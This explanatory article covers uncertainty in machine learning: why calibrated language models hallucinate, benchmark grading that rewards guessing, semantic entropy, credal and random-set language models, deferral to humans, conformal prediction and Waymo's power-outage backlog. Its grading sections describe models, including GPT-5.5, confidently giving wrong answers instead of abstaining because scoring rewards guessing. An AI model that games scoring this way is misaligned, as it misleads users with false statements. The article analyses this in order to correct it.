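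A language model may still assign the right sentence a far lower probability than a wrong one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

### Uncertainty about wording and about facts

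Suppose the rangers use a language model trained on years of written reports from the valley, and ask which animal passed camera 7 at dawn on 3 May. If the model gives "A wolf" and "It was a wolf" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy of its output is 1 bit, but none of that uncertainty is about the animal. If it instead gives "A wolf" and "A deer" 0.5 each, the entropy is still 1 bit, but all of the uncertainty is about the animal.

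Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, removes the uncertainty about wording. The method samples several answers to one question, and a second model checks which answers imply each other. The method groups those answers together and computes the entropy over the groups. The table shows this for ten sampled answers.

| Sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
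|---|---|---|
| 4 "A wolf", 4 "It was a wolf", 2 "A dog" | 1.52 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 4 "A wolf", 4 "A deer", 2 "A dog" | 1.52 bits | 1.52 bits |
| 5 "A deer", 5 "It was a deer" | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If the animal was a wolf, the last row is a confident error. Semantic entropy does not detect it, just as disagreement within an ensemble does not detect a mistake that every member makes.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) tested semantic entropy against their own method in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, using 16 samples per question from Google's Gemma-2-9B. On CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.786 for the plain entropy of the first answer token. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the two measures scored almost the same (0.723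 and 0.729) when the model had no passage to consult. Semantic entropy might do better on longer answers, because the short answers in these tests leave little variation in wording for it to remove.

### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that even perfect training data do not prevent false statements. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts. One of their examples is who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, and where. Which animal appears at camera 7 on a particular morning is nearly as arbitrary.

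The theorem assumes that the n training documents are drawn independently from a fixed source, and that each contains only true statements and at most one such fact. It also assumes that false statements of the same kind greatly outnumber true ones, that after training every statement absent from the data is equally likely to be true, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

The model must also be calibrated at the level of facts. If we take all the statements it generates with probability z, their average probability in real text must also be z. Calibration of single tokens would not be enough. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that sense but mostly produced gibberish.

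With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, the share of false statements is then at least

N₁/n − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

N₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training set, F is the number of true statements, and H is the number of plausible false ones. Suppose there are a million reports, a fifth of which state a fact found nowhere else, and a million plausible false statements for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model must then make false statements at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 19.3% of the time.

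The first term is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. If a fifth of the reports state facts found only once, about a fifth of future reports will state facts absent from the training set, and a calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for new statements. The model cannot tell which new statements are true, and nearly all of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of the probability reserved for unseen facts goes to false statements.

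A model that only repeated its training documents would never make a false statement, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to the fifth of future reports that contain something new. Kalai and Vempala show that the lower bound on the rate of false statements cannot be raised much, since some nearly calibrated models make them at a rate no higher than that of facts seen once in training.

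The theorem does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Catalogues and other authors list most books and articles repeatedly, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a network too small to store every title.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They compare generating an answer with the easier task of classifying an answer as valid or invalid. The classifier is tested on half valid answers and half random errors. The language model serves as the classifier, accepting any answer to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. The model's rate of false answers when generating is then at least about twice its rate of misclassification. For a birthday absent from the training data, the classifier can do little better than guess, so it is wrong nearly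 half the time and the language model's answer is nearly always wrong.

For arbitrary facts, the new bound again starts from the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. The bound tightens slowly as the number of training examples grows. If that share is 20% and each question has 364 wrong answers, as with birthdays, the guaranteed minimum rate of false answers is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

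Other errors occur even when no facts are missing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. The question contained the necessary information, so a measure of how well the training data cover a topic would not have flagged this mistake.

According to both papers, a finished product need not make false statements. A system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no false statements, but it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. The theorem applies to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, because training with the cross-entropy loss tends to make the model calibrated. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, which can lower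 the rate of false statements but make the model less calibrated.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the graphs, note that this kind of calibration differs from the one in their theorem.

### Grading that rewards guessing

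If post-training can remove false statements, the theorem doesn't explain why so many remain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" may score lower than an answer judged fair despite containing false statements.

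Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second model scores 64 and the first 60, although the second made 36 false statements and the first made none.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

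p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

| Probability of being right | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
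| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the model that abstained on 40 questions still scores 60, and the one that guessed scores 64 − 108 = −44.

Some national exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before answering. If the penalty is hidden, a heavier one simply favors models that decline to answer more often. They also want to change the popular benchmarks rather than add special tests for false statements, because one new test would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

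The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that guessing raises a model's score. The main text of the 2025 paper reports no experiment in which a change in grading led developers to produce more honest models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, is more cautious. It says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause false statements.

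The penalty also helps only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in its wrong answers will still give them under a 3-point penalty. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on average than saying "I don't know" under ordinary grading.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) presented the argument in their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and noted that the problem persisted in state-of-the-art models. For example, the website Live in the Future reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy on that test at the time, but when the model did not have the right answer,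 it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining.

Out of 100 questions, that is 57 right answers, roughly 38 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the model would score between −50 and −60, far below the zero it would get by always abstaining. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since GPT-5.5 might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated such a penalty. Live in the Future calls the outcome "structurally inevitable", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports.

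### Training a model to abstain

Developers can include the same penalty in the reward for reinforcement learning, so that training as well as testing favours abstention. Another approach adds a special "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and teaches the model when to assign probability to that token.

Suppose a report in the training data contains the sentence "Camera 7 recorded a wolf", and before the last word the model gives "deer" a probability of 0.6 and "wolf" 0.2. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for "wolf". Training with the special "I don't know" token might instead use 0.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for the token, because the model's first choice, "deer", was wrong. When the first choice is right, the target stays at 1 for the correct word. Over many examples, the model learns to give the token more probability in the kinds of context where it tends to be wrong, and a system can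 abstain when that probability passes a threshold.

The special token needs only an estimate of how often the model's first choice is wrong, and each training example shows whether it was. The proof by Bengs and colleagues that labels cannot teach a network accurate second-order uncertainty therefore does not apply. But many wrong predictions of the next token are only differences in wording. If the report reads "Camera 7 recorded one wolf", a model that predicted "a" instead of "one" was wrong only about the wording. Training the special token on every word would therefore mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts.

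A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Developers can reward it for doing so honestly by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is a form of the Brier score. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.4 if it states 100%.

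There is evidence that models have usable information about their own errors. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's internal activity, or its replies to further questions, helped predict whether its answers were true. According to Manchingal and colleagues, after a model is trained on human feedback, the confidence it states in words is often a better signal than its token probabilities. Fine-tuning needs care, however, because in another experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite, training on new facts first lowered the rate of false statements and later raised it.

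### Random-set language models

Researchers at Oxford Brookes have also applied belief functions and credal sets to language models. In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) trained models to output a belief function for the next token, so that the models can put mass on a pair such as "baseball or basketball" without dividing it between the two words.

Llama 2 and Mistral each have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which can form 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, so the method uses only 8,000. Each set groups tokens whose embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside a trained model) are close together. The last layer then has 40,000 outputs, one for each token and one for each of these sets. The training method follows that of the random-set image classifier.

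Mubashar and colleagues fine-tuned a standard and a random-set version of each of three models. They used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and CoQA. For CoQA, they scored each answer by its similarity to the reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | OpenBookQA, standard | OpenBookQA, random-set | CoQA, standard | CoQA, random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 83.2% | 89.6% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
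| Mistral, 7B | 91.6% | 93.0% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2 | 87.6% | 91.8% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random-set version did better every time, though its gain for Mistral on OpenBookQA was seven questions out of 500. The gains in accuracy and similarity do not show that the models represent ignorance well.

To test that, Mubashar and colleagues replaced the CoQA questions with ones that did not match the passage, and the OpenBookQA answer options with random ones. On CoQA, the average credal width of Llama 2's answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28, and the standard version's entropy rose from 0.39 to 0.90. The two increases were about the same relative to how much each measure varied between questions. On OpenBookQA, the width rose only from 0.00 to 0.02, which was a smaller increase than the entropy's by the same comparison.

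The study did not compare the method with ensembles, semantic entropy or any other rival. Mubashar and colleagues argue that most of those methods are not comparable, because they require several runs or are added to a model after training. They acknowledge that someone has to choose the number of groups by hand. Tokens with similar embeddings may be variants of one word, such as "wolf" and "wolves", and the mass on such a group is a poor measure of uncertainty about facts.

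### Credal language models

In their 2026 paper, Manchingal and colleagues instead freeze a language model's weights and train five small LoRA adapters, each with different settings and a different resample of the training data. Each answer's probability range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any adapter gives it, as in the credal wrapper.

The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is greater than the upper probability of every alternative. If the adapters give "wolf" between 0.60 and 0.85 and "dog" between 0.10 and 0.30, it answers "wolf". If the ranges are 0.35 to 0.85 and 0.10 to 0.50, it returns both animals. This rule needs no confidence threshold, although the number of adapters affects the result, because adding an adapter can widen the ranges but cannot narrow them.

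For free-form answers, the method writes out the most promising texts and merges two of them only if all five adapters classify them as giving the same answer. Some probability always remains on texts it has not written out. The method adds this remainder to the upper probability of every answer, which makes it harder for the model to commit to one. The remainder is a kind of held-back probability, but it covers unexplored texts and may not account for a fact that all five adapters get wrong.

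Merging answers by meaning makes a large difference. On TriviaQA with a passage, one adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals. The rule almost never committed to an answer when applied to the first token, but it still committed with high accuracy when applied to meanings.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy is calculated on the 80% of questions on which each method was most confident, and AUROC measures how well each method separates wrong answers from right ones.

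| Method | CoQA, accuracy | CoQA, AUROC | TriviaQA without passage, accuracy | TriviaQA without passage, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, entropy | 79.5% | 0.786 | 73.5% | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy | 77.5% | 0.709 | 75.0% | 0.723 |
| Same adapters, averaged, entropy | 84.5% | 0.806 | 83.5% | 0.777 |
| Credal model | 85.0% | 0.844 | 84.5% | 0.833 |

The first two rows use the original model without adapters, so fine-tuning may explain much of the credal model's lead over them. The third row, which averages the same adapters, is the fairer comparison. The credal model was only 0.5 and 1 percentage points more accurate than the average, but it was clearly better at detecting errors. On TriviaQA with a passage, averaging was slightly more accurate, at 92.0% compared with 91.5%.

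The credal model succeeded most clearly at withholding answers when the evidence was wrong. Across Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of CoQA questions, but on only 4% to 8% when Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with an unrelated one. The effect was weaker on multiple-choice questions, where the models committed to an answer on 87% to 92% of questions with the original context and 65% to 71% with corrupted context.

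If wrong answers lose κ points, the method can also commit to an answer whenever the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 3, this threshold is 0.75, as in the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, but here it applies to the least confident adapter.

Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that all five adapters share the frozen model's mistakes and can agree on them. They also found that the ranges tend to be too narrow where the model is most confident. The tests covered only short answers. Running five adapters takes about five times the computation of running one model.

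In one test, Gemma committed to an answer on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of ordinary instructions, because safety training had made every adapter begin its response to harmful requests with the same refusal. These commitments were appropriate, but they reflected agreement about what to say rather than knowledge of the subject.

### What credal width responds to

Random-set models use credal width to measure ignorance, so it matters what makes the width change. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *XU-RS*, using two random-set classifiers built from the language models SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B. The classifiers answered four-option medical exam questions and got 49.3% and 45.7% of the 1,273 test questions right.

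Width detected errors less well than a much simpler score, a low probability for the chosen answer. The AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.634 for SmolLM3 and 0.598 for Llama using width, compared with 0.680 and 0.671 using low probability.

One possible cause is the correction that turns the network's outputs into valid masses. In every test prediction, the outputs implied at least one negative mass, which the program set to zero, as in the random-set image classifier. On more than 95% of questions, the remaining masses summed to more than one, so the program scaled them down.

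This scaling lets unrelated answers affect an answer's width. Suppose the masses before scaling are 0.6 on {B, C} and 0.6 on A alone. They add up to 1.2, so the width for C is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the mass on A rises to 0.9, the width for C falls to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, even though the network's output for {B, C} is the same.

Achara and colleagues also traced the width back to words in the question. On 100 questions per model, they blanked out the token that their method ranked as most influential. This changed the width more than blanking out a random token did, by 0.038 for SmolLM3 and 0.045 for Llama. The method therefore finds words that affect the width, but those words may not be medically relevant. Achara and colleagues do not claim that the experiment validates width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

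## Acting on uncertainty by abstaining, deferring or updating

Measuring a model's uncertainty, by any method, has no effect in the valley until someone decides what the camera should do when the uncertainty is high. Ruggieri and Pugnana list four options. The model can withhold an answer, pass the case to another model, pass it to a human expert, or give the user an answer along with its level of uncertainty.

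### Chow's rule

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs d. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when

p ≥ 1 − d

If correcting a wrong label takes a ranger ten minutes and checking a photograph takes one minute, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers from language models leads to the same kind of threshold.

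Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more photographs for the rangers. Suppose a calibrated network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 on 600 of 1,000 photographs, 0.95 on 200, 0.80 on 100 and 0.55 on 100.

| Threshold | Share answered | Wrong labels | Error rate on answered photographs | Rangers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81 | 8.1% | 810 minutes |
| 0.75 | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 460 minutes |
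| 0.90 | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 360 minutes |
| 0.97 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 460 minutes |

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule that answers the same share of photographs makes fewer errors. The rule uses only total doubt, so it doesn't matter whether the doubt arises because a photograph is blurred or because it is unfamiliar. Consistent with this, *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* (2026) reports that when a model referred its most uncertain scans to doctors, the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty gave a steadier trade-off between accuracy and the share of scans answered than either part alone.

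The rule does not help with a wolf that the network labels "deer" at 0.976, because that probability is above the threshold.

### Referring uncertain medical images

Researchers have measured this trade-off on several kinds of medical image. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2026), a model classified 89.7% of images correctly. When it referred the most uncertain 10%, its accuracy on the rest rose to 93.2%, and when it referred 20%, accuracy rose to 95.1%. Out of 1,000 images, the first 100 referrals therefore contain about 42 of the model's 103 errors, and the next 100 contain about 22. Some confident errors remained at both referral rates.

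*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) reports the best ratio of errors caught to cases referred. Withholding 1.8% of predictions removed 35.3% of the errors, so about two in three withheld predictions were wrong. But the study tested only one pair of thresholds, and the part of the data they came from was not documented, so the same ratio can't be assumed at another hospital.

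Gains from deferring can also come from cases that are easy to flag. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a model that outlined tumours on scans deferred 30% of cases, which raised its average overlap with the reference outlines from 0.366 to 0.516 (1 is perfect). The model had found no tumour in 22 of the 35 deferred cases. Removing only those 22, which requires no measure of uncertainty, raised the overlap to 0.450.

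Referral worked less well when the test images differed from the training images. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a model on images of the digestive tract. When the images were split randomly between training and test sets, the model made no errors on the 25% of cases it was most confident about. When the two sets differed in resolution, accuracy was 68.3% on all cases and 85.2% on the most confident 25%. Among those confident cases, the model detected only 61.1% of the abnormal ones.

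The study's accuracy figure, the 61.1% and the 98.5% of normal cases that the model recognised together imply that about 18% of its confident "normal" results were wrong, and no expert would have reviewed those images. This casts doubt on the study's conclusion that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases".

A much larger study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, used a score for the probability of cancer instead of a measure of uncertainty. It estimated what would have happened in Norway's screening programme if the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores had counted as negative. Radiologists would have read about 712,000 fewer examinations, but 107 (1.8%) of the 5,977 cancers they found at screening would have been missed. So would 625 of the 1,812 cancers found between screenings, but radiologists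 had not found those at screening either, so the 107 are the better measure of what automation would have lost.

### Learning to defer to a person

A ranger may be excellent at identifying young foxes in daylight but no better than the network at identifying dark shapes. Chow's rule doesn't account for this difference, because it gives every referral the same penalty. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel gave the name "learning to defer" to methods that take the person's strengths into account.

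One such method, from Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, adds a "defer" output to the softmax layer. Its training data include what a ranger answered for each photograph as well as the true label. If q is the network's output and y the true label, the loss is

−log q(y) − [1 if the ranger was right, otherwise 0] · log q(defer)

Suppose 70% of photographs of a certain kind show deer, 30% show foxes, and the ranger is right about a share r of them. The loss is lowest when the network's outputs for deer, fox and "defer" are 0.7/(1 + r), 0.3/(1 + r) and r/(1 + r). "Defer" is then the highest output exactly when r is above 0.7, which means the ranger is right more often than the network's best guess, deer.

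| Ranger's accuracy | Deer | Fox | Defer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 | Ranger decides |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | Network answers "deer" |

Unlike second-order uncertainty, a ranger's accuracy is an ordinary frequency, so the network can learn it from labels. But the training set contains no wolves, so the network's "defer" output for a wolf, like its other outputs, depends on how it extrapolates. The ranger's accuracy may also change once the ranger stops seeing easy photographs, since people who see only hard cases may tire or lose practice.

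### Conformal prediction

A model can also return a set of answers large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the outputs of any trained network.

1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, which is one minus the probability the network gave to the true animal. A high score means a poor prediction.
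3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, say 0.1, and find the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounding up if necessary. With n = 99 this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new photograph, return every animal whose score would be at most 0.8, which means every animal with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the probabilities are 0.55 for deer, 0.40 for fox and 0.05 for badger, the set is "deer or fox". For a clear photograph of a deer, the set is just "deer".

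The sets contain the true animal with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the network is. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old photographs and the new one is equally likely. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Ties can only raise this chance.

That 90% is an average over all the photographs. If 5% of the photographs show badgers, the sets could contain the true animal for 93% of the deer and foxes but only half of the badgers, and still meet the guarantee.

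*Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI* (Caprio, 2025) describes a version that sets no data aside, using children's heights as the example. It tests a candidate height for the next child by adding it to the list and comparing each height with the average of the others. The candidate's plausibility is the share of heights, including the candidate, whose distance from the average of the others is at least as large as the candidate's. If four children measure 118, 120, 121 and 125 cm, a candidate of 122 cm has a plausibility of 4/5, and one of 140 cm has a plausibility of 1/5. The prediction region contains every height whose plausibility is above α.

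Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If wolves come to make up 5% of photographs and nothing else changes, the sets may contain the true animal only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. On a night when every photograph shows a wolf, the sets never contain the true animal. If the model assigns a wolf a 0.976 probability of being a deer, the wolf gets the set "deer", which is the smallest and most certain-looking set available.

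In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a partial repair that adjusts the working error rate after each case. If the target is 0.1 and the step size is 0.01, the working rate falls by 0.009 when a set misses the truth and rises by 0.001 otherwise. These changes balance when one set in ten is wrong. The method can adapt to snow or a new lens if a ranger soon supplies the true labels, but it doesn't help with wolves, because even a set of all three animals leaves out the wolf.

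### Whether conformal sets measure ignorance

Manchingal and colleagues hold that conformal prediction basically models aleatoric uncertainty, because it compares a score with the distribution of past scores and applies a classical hypothesis test. Caprio argues that it can also measure epistemic uncertainty. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, deriving a credal set from the data and then finding the region from that set gives the same region as conformal prediction. The generalised Hartley measure can then quantify the epistemic uncertainty in the credal set. The size of the region alone cannot quantify it, since a region twice as large does not mean twice the uncertainty.

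The example of the children's heights partly supports Caprio. With four children on the list, no height, however absurd, can have a plausibility below 1/5. With 99 children, the minimum is 1/100. The method therefore leaves more room for unexpected values when there are few observations, as a measure of ignorance should.

The objection is stronger for the camera's photographs. A blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a deer or a fox will get the set "deer or fox" even after a million training photographs, so a large set doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge is lacking. The wolf shows that a set can also be small when knowledge is lacking. Conformal prediction can reflect ignorance that comes from having few observations, but it assumes that the next observation comes from the same source, so it can't reflect ignorance about whether that is true. The position paper mentions recent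 credal versions of conformal prediction as progress, so the disagreement is partly about which version to judge.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A credal set does not by itself determine what to do. Suppose a self-driving car detects something on the road, and its model gives a probability between 0.001 and 0.015 that it is a solid obstacle. A collision carries a loss of 100, and braking carries a loss of 1 whether or not the obstacle is real.

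| Probability of an obstacle | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (lowest) | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.008 (midpoint) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.015 (highest) | 1.5 | 1 |

A car that uses the midpoint continues, because 0.8 is less than 1, while one that minimises its worst expected loss brakes, because 1 is less than 1.5. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent chooses in a similar way.

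Another rule minimises the largest regret, where regret is the difference between an action's loss and the loss of the best action at the same probability. The largest regret is 0.5 for continuing and 0.9 for braking, so this car continues. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. It allows both actions here, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

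Over 1,000 such moments, always braking gives a total loss of 1,000. Always continuing gives a loss of 800 if the midpoint is right, with eight collisions, and 1,500 if the highest probability is right, with fifteen. The range gives no reason to prefer either probability, so an engineer who picks a rule must judge how much loss to accept for protection against the upper end.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the car can look again. Suppose slowing down incurs a loss of 0.2 and always reveals a real obstacle in time to brake. The expected loss is then 0.2 plus the probability of an obstacle, so it is at most 0.215. The car slows down under the midpoint, worst-case and regret rules.

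### Elga's two bets

In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga objected that rules for sets of probabilities can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a ranger thinks the probability of a wolf passing the camera this month is between 0.1 and 0.8. The ranger knows that a friend will offer two bets, one straight after the other.

| | Wolf passes | No wolf passes | Expected value over the range |
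|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −€10 | +€15 | −€5 to +€12.50 |
| Bet B | +€15 | −€10 | −€7.50 to +€10 |
| Both | +€5 | +€5 | +€5 |

A ranger who judges each bet alone by its worst expected value refuses both and misses the guaranteed €5 from taking both. Levi's rule at least permits the same refusals. Someone with a single probability never refuses both, because A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6, B is favourable if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concluded that rational people should have single probabilities.

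One reply is that the ranger should plan ahead. After accepting A, accepting B guarantees €5, while refusing it leaves an expected loss of €5 in the worst case, so a ranger following the worst-case rule accepts B. After refusing A, the ranger also refuses B under this rule and gains nothing. A ranger who foresees this accepts both bets and gets the €5. So the objection applies to the worst-case rule only when the ranger uses it on each bet separately.

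Levi's rule is harder to defend by appealing to planning. Its defenders can add a requirement never to complete a sequence of choices that is certain to do worse than another. A ranger who has refused A would then have to accept B. Elga objects that the earlier refusal has no effect on what B now pays, so it is hard to see why it should make an optional bet compulsory. Jake Chandler replied in 2014 that Elga's principle is stronger than Elga had justified, and that at least one rule for sets of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version.

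Not everyone would agree that refusing both bets is irrational if the second comes as a surprise, because the ranger didn't know a certain gain was possible when refusing the first. A car should apply a cautious rule to whole plans, since a series of individually cautious choices can add up to a plan that is worse than an alternative in every case.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, but the appropriate penalty can change quickly, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the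 outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that signals began to fail around noon and that its vehicles had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and workers retrieved it after the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

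SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles. It also describes more serious consequences than Waymo does, with at least three vehicles hindering emergency services and one ambulance delayed by 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

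Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles. Suppose each request takes a minute to answer. If 800 requests arrive evenly over an hour, about 13 workers can handle them without delay. If all 800 arrive in the same minute, the last vehicle waits more than 11 minutes, even if all 70 workers work on nothing else.

The right threshold for asking depends on that wait. Suppose a wrong crossing does 1,000 units of harm and each minute spent blocking a junction does 1. A vehicle should then ask if its chance of being wrong is above 0.0005 when the wait is half a minute, but only above 0.011 when the wait is 11 minutes. A vehicle that is 99.5% sure should therefore ask on an ordinary day and drive on during the outage, provided the blackout has not made its confidence less reliable.

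The harm is even greater than this, because a waiting vehicle delays others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to clear if remote workers treat each vehicle separately. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

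The requests shared a cause, so telling the vehicles that the region had lost power could have resolved most of them. Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there don't have to send a request at each dark signal, as a Waymo manager explained in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

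Outsiders cannot easily check how much spare capacity such companies have. Seven of them answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Hospitals usually have more time, since a mammogram can wait until the next day. One patient's difficult scan also doesn't normally make the next patient's difficult, but a new scanner or a change in image resolution can make many scans difficult at once. In the endoscopy study, even referring 75% of the images left many errors after the resolution changed. If a clinic had only enough staff to review one image in ten, its review backlog would grow every day while the results it didn't refer became less reliable.

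### Collecting new data after deployment

Waymo's update deals with dark traffic signals but not with other unexpected events. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after vehicles stopped at flooded streets. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engineers who collect data on each kind of failure only after it happens will always be too late to prevent the first one.

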